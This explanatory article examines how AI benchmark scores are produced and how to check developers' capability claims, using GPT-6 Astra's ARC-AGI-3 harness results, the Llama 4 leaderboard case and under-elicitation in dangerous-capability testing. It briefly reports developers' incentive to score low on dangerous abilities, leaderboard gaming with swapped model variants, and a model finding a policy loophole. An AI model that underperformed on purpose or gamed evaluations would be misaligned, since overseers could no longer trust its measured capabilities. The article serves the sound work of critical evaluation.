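# Checking AI companies' capability claims against evaluation results

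## How a benchmark score is produced and who reports it

A capability claim is an AI developer's public statement that its system can or cannot do something, and the usual evidence for it is a benchmark score. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. The tasks might be a few hundred multiple-choice science questions, or a few hundred faults in real software that a model has to repair, and the score is usually a percentage. Most often the developer chose the benchmark, ran it and published the result itself, which makes the result a self-reported score. If somebody else runs the same benchmark on the same model, that is an independent re-run.

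Benchmarks have steered AI research for decades. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes a 1987 speech benchmark from DARPA, the US military's research agency, on which the most advanced AI of the day did no better than simple statistical methods. This helped cause a long slump in funding. In 2012 a neural network beat its rivals on ImageNet, an image-classification benchmark, and funding and interest returned. Companies now publish many scores at once. For example, OpenAI's launch post for its model GPT-6 Astra, also titled *GPT-6 Astra*, has a table of about forty results.

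### The steps behind one score

Suppose a developer has a new model, M, and a benchmark of 100 programming tasks. Producing a percentage score for M requires several choices.

The developer starts by choosing tasks. Some benchmarks are public, such as GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, or SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from real Python projects. Others belong to the developer, as in the eight rows of OpenAI's table labelled "internal". Developers do not always run every problem in a public benchmark. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs and collects benchmark results, notes in *Why benchmarking is hard* that OpenAI used only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems for its o3 and o4-mini models because of trouble with the test infrastructure.

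A score also depends on the version of the model tested. A developer saves many snapshots of a model during training, and it may test the model with or without the filters that block dangerous requests. These filters can change what a score measures. Digital Applied (2026) reviewed the system card for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 (a system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to describe its testing, abilities and risks). On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, 20.9% of Fable 5's trials ran into a safety refusal and an older model, Opus 4.8, took over partway, so Fable 5's reported score partly reflects Opus 4.8's performance.

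The harness, often called a scaffold, is the software around a model during a test that sets its tools, memory and prompts. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates the evaluation harness, which hands out the tasks and records and grades the work, from the agent harness, which passes the model's requests to its tools and returns the results. Anyone who tests an "agent" tests the model and the agent harness together. Epoch AI reports that switching the harness alone changed scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, a larger effect than any other choice in setting up the benchmark.

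The wording of the prompt usually matters less, at least for recent models on simple tests. Four public code libraries that run GPQA Diamond each use different instructions, and their default randomness settings also differ. When Epoch AI varied both with an open model, gpt-oss, the average score ranged from 74% to 80%, but chance could explain that spread on so few questions. The computer running the test can also affect the score. Anthropic found that under a strict memory limit, a momentary spike in memory use could shut down the test environment and cause the model to fail a task it would otherwise have passed. Its engineers then ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six different allocations of computing resources to measure the effect.

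Reasoning effort is a setting for how much a model may think before it answers. More thinking costs more and often helps on hard tasks. One coding score that Digital Applied took from the Fable 5 card rose from about 11.5% at low effort to 30.9% at maximum. OpenAI explains under its Astra table that each score is the highest at any effort level, which may not be the level a customer would pay for.

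Models also give different answers to the same question on different runs, so the tester has to decide how many attempts each task gets and how to count them. If M always solves 50 of the 100 tasks, never solves 20, and solves each of the other 30 half the time, it scores 65% on average with one attempt per task (50 plus half of 30). If it gets four attempts and a task counts as solved when any attempt succeeds, the average rises to 78%, because all four attempts at an uncertain task fail only about 6% of the time. If all four attempts have to succeed, the average falls to 52%.

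These measures are called pass@k, for at least one success in k attempts, and pass^k, for success in all k. If a model solves a task with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the task scores 1 − (1 − p)^k on pass@k and p^k on pass^k. The benchmark score is the average over all tasks. The number of attempts allowed can make a large difference in practice. On SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a program does without its source code, OpenAI reported 88.0% for Astra in a single attempt and 99.2% within four.

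Suppose, finally, that an outsider runs M in a plain harness at low effort and gets 48%. The same model and the same 100 tasks now have three scores:

| Who ran it | Harness | Reasoning effort | Attempts | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer | Model can run its own code | Maximum | Four, any success counts | 78% |
| Developer | Model can run its own code | Maximum | One | 65% |
| Outsider | No tools | Low | One | 48% |

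All three are correct. They differ because of elicitation, which is everything a tester does to get the best performance out of a model, such as prompting, providing tools and allowing repeated attempts. The outsider elicited less than the developer, and anyone who saw only the 48% would underrate M. A low score is harder to interpret than a high one because it may reflect a weak model or a tester who did not try very hard.

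An independent tester's score can also be lower for reasons the tester didn't choose. Independent testers often reach a model through a third-party provider, and Epoch AI found providers that cut answers short, returned empty ones or refused requests when traffic was heavy. One provider never received the reasoning-effort setting, so gpt-oss performed the same at all three levels. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reported that scores on one benchmark differed by 23 percentage points between its own connection method and the standard one.

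After the run, code can grade the model's answer by comparing it with a key, or grade a program the model wrote by running a test suite on it. This is fast and repeatable, but it can mark a valid answer wrong if the form is unexpected. A second AI model can grade open-ended work, though its verdicts vary from run to run and need checking against human judgement. Human experts are the most trusted graders but also the slowest. Any of these methods can give a wrong score if the task is badly written. Anthropic describes a flight-booking problem in which its Opus 4.5 model found a loophole in the airline's policy and got the customer a better result, but the grader marked this as a failure.

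The last step is to average the results. Testers usually run GPQA Diamond between 8 and 32 times and report the mean, while Anthropic averaged most of its Fable 5 coding scores over five trials. Some publishers also combine several benchmarks into one index, which requires them to choose how much weight to give each one.

### Who publishes scores

Developers publish the most benchmark scores. They put the main scores in the launch post and the details in a system card, often released the same day. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages long. The two names refer to the same model weights (the numbers that training produces) with stricter and looser safeguards, and each section identifies which configuration Anthropic tested. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations itself but generally copied rival models' scores from the rivals' own publications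 or public leaderboards, so a comparison table can mix results from several companies' testing methods. Scores can also change after publication. According to the change log of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company revised Astra's scores on a set of health evaluations on September 22, nineteen days after launch, because it had misconfigured the earlier runs.

Benchmark owners are a second source of scores. The organisation that wrote a test often keeps the official leaderboard and may run new models itself. It sometimes records more than one score for the same model. EconoTimes (2026) reported that ARC Prize, which operates the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3, recorded 62.7% for Astra in one harness and 99.9% in another.

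Independent testers run many models under one procedure. *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes how Artificial Analysis builds its index from nine benchmarks in four equally weighted categories, and lists the number of questions, number of repeats, grading method and tool use for each benchmark. Five of the nine use private test sets, which a developer cannot easily train on. Epoch AI runs some benchmarks itself and takes other results from official leaderboards or primary sources. A score on an independent website therefore does not always come from an independent test, and it is worth checking who ran it.

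Governments have also started to test models. The US standards agency NIST reports that its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has evaluated the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. NIST also has a voluntary programme that tests developers' models on unseen data, starting with image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to Defense One (2026). Auditors, who may see evidence that a company keeps from the public, are still rare, so they need separate treatment.

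### Who relies on the scores, and what developers gain from them

Buyers use scores to choose between products, so the details above can cost them money. A support agent that handles a request correctly 75% of the time will get three in a row right only about 42% of the time, which a pass@k figure doesn't show. Governments are buyers too, and CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, the US government's purchasing agency, to support AI evaluation in federal procurement.

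Investors also react to reported performance. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) links the January 2025 release of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that did well against costlier systems, to a temporary fall of over a trillion dollars in the value of large US technology stocks. Investors worried about the model's low training cost as much as its scores, but the low cost was worrying only because the model scored well.

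Journalists often get the developer's account first. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, describes a closed press briefing on the day of the Astra launch and materials supplied in advance that called the model "the world's best computer use model". On the same day, Artificial Analysis published *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which placed the model level with its predecessor on the general index but ahead of it on coding. A reporter on deadline may have had only the developer's account. Companies also use test results as part of showing regulators that they have assessed their risks. Anthropic names a California law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI among the rules that its testing framework serves.

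Developers benefit from high scores on tests of useful abilities, which attract customers, investors and press coverage. They therefore have a reason to pick favourable benchmarks, work hard to get the model to perform well on them, and report the best of several runs. In 2025, critics accused Meta of going further by using special variants of its Llama 4 model to climb a leaderboard and perhaps training on test data, which Meta disputed.

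For dangerous abilities, developers have an incentive to score low, because a high score brings obligations. OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability under its own safety rules, meaning that with the right tools the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The company then encrypted stored copies of the model, initially restricted its internal use, and paused internal work that did not comply with the new controls. The Next Web (2026) reports that the model's cyber capability had also delayed its release. Anthropic accepts that the filters on Fable 5.1 will block some harmless requests, which makes the model less useful to paying customers. A developer that tested less thoroughly, and so scored lower, could avoid many of these restrictions and delays.

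None of this shows that any particular score is wrong. The incentives are also mixed in cybersecurity, because defenders will pay for the same skill that attackers misuse. OpenAI advertised Astra's perfect score on a test of writing working exploits near the top of its launch post. But incentives do affect how much weight a statement deserves. OpenAI's finding that its model had crossed the Critical line was against OpenAI's interests, which makes it more believable. Anthropic's judgement that Mythos 5.1 falls short of replacing the rare experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons is convenient for Anthropic, which holds it "with some uncertainty". The judgement may well be right, but an outsider needs to know how hard the testers tried.

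There is no settled procedure for deciding when a published result gives an outsider good reason to believe or doubt a company's claim. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduced draft guidance in January 2026, NIST wrote that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge".

A reader can start with the wording of the claim and the results missing from it, then ask whether the models ran under the same conditions and whether the difference between them is larger than chance would explain. The reader can then check whether the test questions leaked or contained errors, and whether the model did the task or cheated. After that, it helps to know what outsiders found when they repeated the test, what the company disclosed, what an auditor could confirm, and what the law requires.

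## What the claim says and which results are missing

Launch announcements mix precise claims with vague ones. OpenAI's post on GPT-6 Astra reports a score of 72.6% on the offline tasks of OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer. A rerun that scored 60% would cast doubt on that claim. The post also opens by calling Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model", and it is harder to think of a result that would make OpenAI withdraw "most intelligent". The post's own table ranks Astra fourth of six models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, with a score of 61.2, behind three of Anthropic's models. This ranking doesn't contradict the claim because OpenAI never defined "intelligent".

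### Restating a claim so that a test could contradict it

To check a claim, a reader needs to know which system it covers, on which tasks, compared with what, and under what conditions. The table lists these details for two claims from the Astra launch, as far as public statements provide them.

| | "The world's best computer use model" | "Welcome to the AGI era" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System | Astra, in OpenAI's research environment or through its API | Probably Astra |
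| Tasks | Three benchmarks, including OSWorld 2.0 | Most economically valuable work, if OpenAI's own definition applies |
| Compared with | Up to three other models per benchmark | Humans |
| Conditions | Best score at any reasoning effort | Not stated |

The results support a narrower version of the computer-use claim. At the effort setting where it scores best, Astra earns more partial credit on the offline OSWorld 2.0 tasks than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol (65.7%), or Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 (70.2%). Showing that it is the "world's best" would require scores for every serious rival, and OpenAI's table has none for Claude Fable 5.1 on any of the three computer-use benchmarks.

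A model's name does not always identify which system a claim covers. OpenAI measured Astra's perfect score for writing exploits on a version without production safeguards. The version that customers got at launch refuses to write even proof-of-concept exploits.

The claim about artificial general intelligence (AGI) is much vaguer. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, closed the launch-day press briefing with the phrase "AGI era." According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), Brockman personally believes that OpenAI has reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualifies. No test could contradict the more guarded version in Gizmodo's *OpenAI claims we're in the AGI era with release of GPT-6 Astra*, that it is "not unreasonable to feel" that the era has begun. The launch post doesn't contain the phrase "AGI era," and Android Authority's *OpenAI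 launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) notes that the company isn't officially calling the model AGI.

OpenAI's definition, which Franzen set beside Brockman's line, is "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A test could disprove a claim based on that definition. Testers would list paid tasks covering most of the economy, give the same assignments to Astra and to experienced workers, and have clients judge the results without knowing who did what. The claim would fail if Astra lost on half the work or more. OpenAI's launch table compares Astra only with other AI models. On AutomationBench, one of the professional tests, Astra scored 41.4% and the next-best model scored 31.4%, but without a human score, the results don't show whether a competent employee would do better.

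The launch post does cite a comparison with people on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games that come without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation defines AGI by learning rather than by work, as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, just as efficiently. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, in the harness that gave Astra its nearly perfect score, the model needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. The foundation called this a step change in what frontier models can do, but repeated its warning from the test's launch that saturating it would not be "proof of achieving AGI". The games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals, unlike most of real life.

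ARC Prize's position is consistent. People can solve every one of these games, so a system that could not learn them would fall short of the foundation's definition, but learning them meets only one requirement among many. OpenAI quoted the foundation's Greg Kamradt on Astra "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark" and left out the warning. Brockman may still be right about AGI, but this test can't settle whether he is. Gizmodo recalled that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had earlier in the year called AGI "not a super useful term", which is about right for anyone trying to check a claim.

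### Whether the test measures the ability in the claim

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. A score can be precise even when the test's construct validity is low. The concept comes from psychology, where researchers needed to test traits, such as personality, that nobody can observe directly. In AI, the problem is usually that a claim uses a broad term but the tests behind it cover only narrow tasks. GSM8K, for example, consists of grade-school maths word problems, graded on whether the final answer matches the key. A high score is good evidence that a model can solve such problems, but weaker evidence of "logical reasoning".

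In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how well benchmark designers close this gap. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and a language model cut those to 522. A team of 29 experts sorted the rest by hand and kept 445 that introduced a benchmark. For each benchmark, they recorded what it set out to measure, where its tasks came from, how it scored answers and what its designers concluded.

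Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined the ability they were testing, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, covering words like "harmlessness" that have no agreed meaning. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence that the benchmark was a valid measure, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. These percentages are approximate because two reviewers reading the same paper agreed only moderately, with a score of 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The review also left out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, many of which appear in launch tables.

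Borrowed questions cause a less obvious problem. AIME is an American maths contest that developers often use as a benchmark. Contestants can't use calculators, so the problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. Bean and colleagues point out that a model's AIME score would not predict how well it handles larger numbers.

Researchers can also check validity statistically. If two benchmarks both measure reasoning, they should rank models in a similar order and agree with each other more than with tests of something else. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analysed the 48 that gave usable rankings. Reasoning benchmarks agreed with knowledge benchmarks about as well as with one another. A launch table with a "reasoning" row and a "knowledge" row may therefore present much the same evidence twice. Sharing a scoring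 format predicted agreement between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as sharing a concept did.

BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, seems to measure reasoning more than bias. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might pick John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Models' accuracy on BBQ tracked their results on reasoning tests more closely than their results on other bias tests. This matters because BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result in a commercial release. Desai and colleagues caution that they did not separate out general ability, which may raise a strong model's scores on every test and explain part of the overlap.

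For a buyer, the mismatch can be as ordinary as a difference in programming language. In *BenchBrowser*, Diddee, Yauney and colleagues (2026) built a search tool for test questions and found that programming benchmarks lean heavily towards Python. A company that works in Go therefore learns less from a "programming" score than it might expect.

### Why a score supports "it can" better than "it cannot"

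Suppose a model would solve a share C of a benchmark's tasks if somebody got the best possible performance out of it, and a particular tester measures a share S. Leaving aside chance, leaked questions and cheating, S cannot be higher than C, but it can be much lower. So if S is above some threshold T, C is too, but if S is below T, C could be on either side.

To show that the model *cannot* reach the threshold T, the tester needs a separate argument that better elicitation would raise the score S by at most some amount g, with S + g still below T. The score itself gives no information about g. If T is 50% and S is 30%, the claim holds if g is at most 15 points but fails if g might be 40.

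A claim that a model "can" do a task also tells readers little about how reliably the model does it, since one success in a hundred attempts is enough to show that the task is possible.

Better elicitation can raise a model's score substantially. In OpenAI's table, GPT-5.6 Sol scores 5.5% on a set of recent browser vulnerabilities, against 39.0% for Astra. According to a footnote, Sol's figure is an artefact of a 300-turn limit, and Sol reached 11.5% at similar settings when it hit the limit less often. The higher score reduces Astra's lead from about sevenfold to a little over threefold, so readers who skip the footnote will underestimate Sol.

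Sceptics of AI make the same mistake as companies. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, examined 18,574 academic papers that tested language models on applied work such as medicine and law. The typical paper used a model well behind the best one publicly available at the time, yet an estimated 52.5% of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general. Of the full papers on models with a reasoning mode, only 21.2% disclosed whether it was on. Small handicaps in a test setup also compound. If nine independent handicaps each preserved 90% of a model's performance, only 39% would remain (0.9 to the ninth power). Gringras and Salahshoor do not argue that a better model would have reversed any particular finding, because they did not rerun the tests. But if GPT-4o mini fails at diagnosis without tools, that does not show that AI in general fails at it.

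"Cannot" claims matter most to companies when they argue that a model lacks dangerous abilities. Such an argument needs a threshold, a reason to think it marks real danger, and an account of how hard the testers tried. In 2025, reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic often left these out. OpenAI reported four biology tests for its o3 model, which did very well on one and matched or beat human experts on the others. The company concluded that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats but were not there yet, and it did not explain what result would have changed that conclusion. Google DeepMind supported a similar conclusion about Gemini 2.5 Pro with six multiple-choice tests and no human comparison. Anthropic stressed that Claude Sonnet 4 was weaker than Claude Opus 4, a model it thought might be dangerous, but that comparison does not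 show that Sonnet 4 was safe.

Some results also suggested that the testers had not drawn out their models' full abilities. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic measured 0.24 for Claude Sonnet 3.7. METR, an independent evaluator, had already measured 0.51 for the older Sonnet 3.6. Google DeepMind's score on its one test of AI research ability rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when it recalculated the result to allow several attempts. Outside researchers repeated some of Meta's cyber tests with better elicitation, and the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Meta was still correct to conclude that its model did not have dangerous cyber abilities, but its tests had given no good reason to believe this.

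The companies have answered parts of this criticism. Anthropic cautioned that its RE-Bench scores were not directly comparable with METR's, though it did not explain why. By the time of the Astra launch, OpenAI was running its cyber tests without production safeguards, and it lifted a six-hour time limit on one of them to measure the model's capabilities more fully. A company may have good reasons to keep the details of a weapons test secret, but it could still publish what result would change its conclusion.

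### Which results developers choose to show

Developers run many more tests than they advertise, and their choice of which results to publish can mislead readers even if every number is accurate.

Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, recorded every benchmark that 11 major developers mentioned when announcing 139 models during 2025, 231 in total. Of these, 63.2% appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 38.5% appeared in only one release. Even the most common benchmark, AIME 2025, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements. Readers comparing two companies' models from launch posts would often find few tests in common.

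Developers also disagreed about what the tests measure. LiveCodeBench's designers describe it as a test of coding, but only 53.7% of the releases that cited it presented it that way. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai sometimes listed it under reasoning, and xAI moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence". Developers had wholly or partly created 36 of the benchmarks on which they reported their own models' results, including ten from OpenAI.

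This is weaker evidence of cherry-picking than it may seem. The study covered image, audio and video models as well as chatbots, and these need different tests. A benchmark published in November also had little chance of appearing in many 2025 releases. Baack and colleagues left out model cards, so some results missing from an announcement may have been in the longer document published with it. Still, their figures show that launch posts are a poor basis for comparing models, whatever the developers' motives.

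### Llama 4 and the leaderboard

The best-documented case of selection involves Chatbot Arena, a website that publicly ranks models based on people's votes between answers from two unnamed models. In early April 2025, Maverick, one of Meta's new Llama 4 models, rose to second place, which puzzled users because it did not seem that good. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, a news article, relayed a likely explanation: Meta had entered a version "optimized for conversationality" that differed from the one it released.

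Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) suggested that the problem was wider. The researchers had analysed 2 million of the site's comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They found that companies could test several private versions of a model at once without having to publish the results. Meta had tested 27 in March alone, or 43 counting the site's separate ranking for vision models. Google had tested 10. According to The Decoder, the researchers also found that the site had deactivated 205 of the 243 models without explanation, which can distort the ranking of those that remain. Cohere, which took part in the research, had an interest in the outcome because its own models are on the leaderboard. It had also tested four private versions.

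LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, rejected the charge of favouritism in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that any company could submit as many versions as the site had room for, and that large companies submitted more because they built more. It also said that when the researchers entered the same model twice, the scores of 1069 and 1054 differed by no more than chance would explain. In a separate statement, quoted by The Decoder, LMArena said it was "a positive thing" if private testing helped companies to please users.

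This is a reasonable answer to the complaint about unequal treatment, but it doesn't address selection. A company that tests 27 versions and publishes only the best score will tend to publish one inflated by chance, because of the random variation that LMArena pointed to. Giving every company the same opportunity would not make the published scores more accurate.

Meta denied a separate accusation, that it had trained Llama 4 on test questions. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led generative AI at the company, attributed outsiders' trouble in reproducing its results to differences between cloud services, according to Particle.news' *Yann LeCun Says Meta "Fudged" Llama 4 Benchmarks*. But Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times as he was leaving the company that "results were fudged a little bit", according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.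 Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged': Departing Meta AI Chief Confirms Llama 4 Benchmark Manipulation* quotes him as saying that the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results". LeCun was leaving to found a startup and was openly critical of Meta, so his account should be treated with some caution, but it fits what users had noticed at the time. It supports the accusation that Meta swapped models but is not evidence that Meta trained on test questions.

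The leaderboard, now called Arena, has since tightened its rules. Under a policy dated April 30, 2026, a company must confirm in writing that the model it submits before release is identical to the one it intends to release. Arena removes the model if the public version differs or if the company does not release it within two weeks of the score. These rules would have caught the Maverick switch, but they would not by themselves stop a company from testing many versions and releasing the one that scored best.

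### Signs that a result is missing

Blank cells are the easiest omissions to spot, and some have innocent explanations. OpenAI's table has no Fable scores on three biology and chemistry tests because, according to a footnote, the Fable models refuse most of the questions. According to another footnote, Anthropic changed the tasks and grading of OSWorld 2.0 when it tested Fable 5.1, which would explain why OpenAI did not copy that score. An unexplained blank is a reason to check the rival's system card and the benchmark's own leaderboard. Checking them can also turn up a second score for the model being launched. For example, OpenAI's post includes only the higher of Astra's two main ARC-AGI-3 results, but ARC Prize's page has both.

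It also helps to check whether the table gives a score for the developer's previous model. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, Astra scored 57.2% with tools, behind all three Claude models in the table. The cell for GPT-5.6 Sol is empty, so a reader can't tell whether Astra improved on it. Comparing the new table with the one from the developer's last launch will show whether any benchmarks have disappeared.

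Sometimes a company mentions a test but never gives the result. Meta announced that it had tested Llama 4 for biological and cyber risks, but it did not publish the scores. A company can also drop a caveat between releases. In its report on Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic wrote that one set of biology tests could no longer rule out danger because models were scoring too high on it. In its next report, on the Claude 4 models, Anthropic used the same tests without repeating the warning.

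Publishing unflattering results counts in a developer's favour, because a developer that was hiding every bad result would leave them out. OpenAI published the Humanity's Last Exam scores even though Astra came last of the four models with a result, and it included the Artificial Analysis index on which three Claude models beat its own.

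## Whether the models were tested under the same conditions

OpenAI's launch table for GPT-6 Astra lists ARC-AGI-3 scores of 99.9% for Astra, 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. OpenAI explains in a footnote that it used its own harness for Astra, "which changes two settings to better match real-world performance". Sol's 7.8% came from a different harness. Both scores are correct, but they don't show how much better Astra is than Sol under the same conditions. The public results make it possible to estimate how much the settings contributed to the gap.

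### How ARC-AGI-3 works

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's launch paper, describes puzzle games played on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. On each turn the player sees the grid and can press one of at most five keys, undo the last move or select a cell. The player has to find out what the actions do and what counts as winning. Each game has several levels, and the later ones combine ideas from the earlier ones.

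The model scores higher the fewer actions it takes. If a typical successful human took h actions on a level and the model took a, the model scores (h/a)² on that level. A model that takes twice as many actions as the human gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count more toward the total, which cannot exceed 100%. Private thinking doesn't count as an action.

Anyone can play the 25 public games. ARC Prize tests commercial models on another 55, which it calls semi-private because it doesn't publish them but has to send them to the companies' servers. It uses a further 55 for its own competition. The scores in OpenAI's table are for the semi-private games.

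### What the two harnesses remember

On each turn, the harness sends the model the current grid and whatever it has kept from earlier turns. The model reasons privately, then writes a visible reply that ends with an action. The harness carries out the action.

ARC Prize's standard harness keeps the model's visible replies and discards its private reasoning. The launch paper's instructions to the model include the line "Your entire reply will be carried to the next turn." If a model works out that red blocks push blue ones but replies only "left", it will have to work out the rule again on the next turn. When OpenAI examined the harness in July 2026, the harness also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. At one character per cell, that is enough for about 42 grids of 4,096 cells each, and a game can run to hundreds of grids.

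The other harness, the provider adapter, uses memory features that the model's developer designed. For Astra, it keeps the model's private reasoning from turn to turn in a form that ARC Prize can't read. It also uses compaction, which replaces the older parts of a long conversation with a summary.

ARC Prize ran Astra in both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, provider adapter |
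| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

The harness affected Astra's score more than the amount of reasoning did. With reasoning turned off, Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter, 34 percentage points above its best result in the standard harness. The adapter runs also cost less at every effort level. On the 167 combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved in both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens (the units of text that companies charge for) in the adapter.

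In the standard harness, Astra scored higher with no reasoning (35.2%) than with low effort (17.5%), which seems odd. This may be because a model without private reasoning does its working in the visible reply, which this harness keeps. Chance may also play a part, because ARC Prize runs each test only once. For the same reason, the small differences between the adapter scores probably mean little. ARC Prize's testing policy also limits spending to $10,000 per run, and every one of these runs exceeded that. If ARC Prize held other models to the limit, that is another difference in conditions.

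### What two settings did for GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI had argued for its own settings in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), about five weeks before Astra came out. Sol had solved open problems in mathematics and beaten Pokémon FireRed, yet it scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize had already studied 160 attempts by two earlier models in *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, which inspired OpenAI's staff to look closely at Sol's attempts. They saw Sol spend a long time on each move without getting far, and they traced much of the trouble to the harness, which was deleting first Sol's reasoning and then its oldest moves.

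OpenAI then ran Sol on the public games with retained reasoning and compaction, the two features that the adapter later gave Astra. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while Sol wrote about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI says Sol spent less time on each action because it no longer had to interpret the game from scratch. Poor memory therefore explained much of Sol's low score, but not all, since Sol still scored below OpenAI's estimate of 48% for the average human tester.

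Zeng, Wang and colleagues report a much higher score for the same model in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, where Sol scored 95.35% on the public games. Their harness, Schema, has the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happens, and use it to plan. The score is self-reported, and when a game scored below 80, the researchers reran it at higher effort and kept the better result. Harness designers can also study the public games in advance. To show how little a public score can mean, ARC Prize released a harness that gets 100% on every public game by replaying human moves.

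### Comparing Astra with Sol

The main results for the two models fit in a small table:

| Harness | Sol, public games | Sol, semi-private games | Astra, semi-private games |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 13.3% | 7.8% | 62.7% |
| Retained reasoning and compaction | 38.3% | Not given | 99.9% |

OpenAI's launch table compares Astra's 99.9% with the other model's 7.8%, but the two scores come from different harnesses. With both models in the standard harness at maximum effort, the scores are 62.7% and 7.8%, which reduces Astra's lead from about thirteenfold to about eightfold. That is still a very large improvement, and OpenAI could have advertised it without a footnote.

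Many readers never saw the footnote. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the site's launch coverage repeated the comparison of 99.9% with 7.8% without mentioning the harness.

Comparing both models in the adapter would also be fair, but neither OpenAI's launch post nor ARC Prize's report on Astra gives a score for Sol in the adapter on the semi-private games. The nearest result is Sol's 38.3% on the public games, and it is unclear how to convert that to a semi-private score. The launch paper describes the private games as much harder than the public ones, whereas ARC Prize's current policy describes the semi-private games as easier than the public ones. Sol's two scores in the standard harness fit the launch paper better. If the settings had nearly tripled Sol's semi-private score too, it would have reached about 22%, but this is only a guess.

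### A common harness or the developer's own

ARC Prize gives every model the same plain interface because it wants to know how well a model handles a problem that nobody prepared it for, and a harness can contain a lot of human preparation. Before launch, ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games, then tried those harnesses on the rest. The results were very uneven. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% in a version of one game, but in another game it scored 0% with or without the harness.

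OpenAI argues that its settings match how people use its models. It trains the models to keep their reasoning and runs them that way in ChatGPT and Codex, its coding product, so a test that deletes the reasoning after every move puts them in conditions few customers will encounter. Any developer can switch on the same features. The Decoder accepted that benchmarks always measure the technical setup along with the model, but pointed out that ARC-AGI-3 is meant to test the model itself.

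OpenAI seems to be right about these settings. Letting a model keep its earlier reasoning gives it no hints about the games, so the uneven results from specially built harnesses are weak evidence against OpenAI's view. The launch paper predicted that the best general ideas from outside harnesses would end up in the companies' own products, and retained reasoning is one such idea. It also makes the comparison with people fairer, since a human player remembers why they made their last move.

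Some harnesses give a model an advantage over the human testers. ARC Prize also tried Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness where the model could write and run code. Astra built its own tools, including a maze solver for one game. The human testers had no such help, so ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

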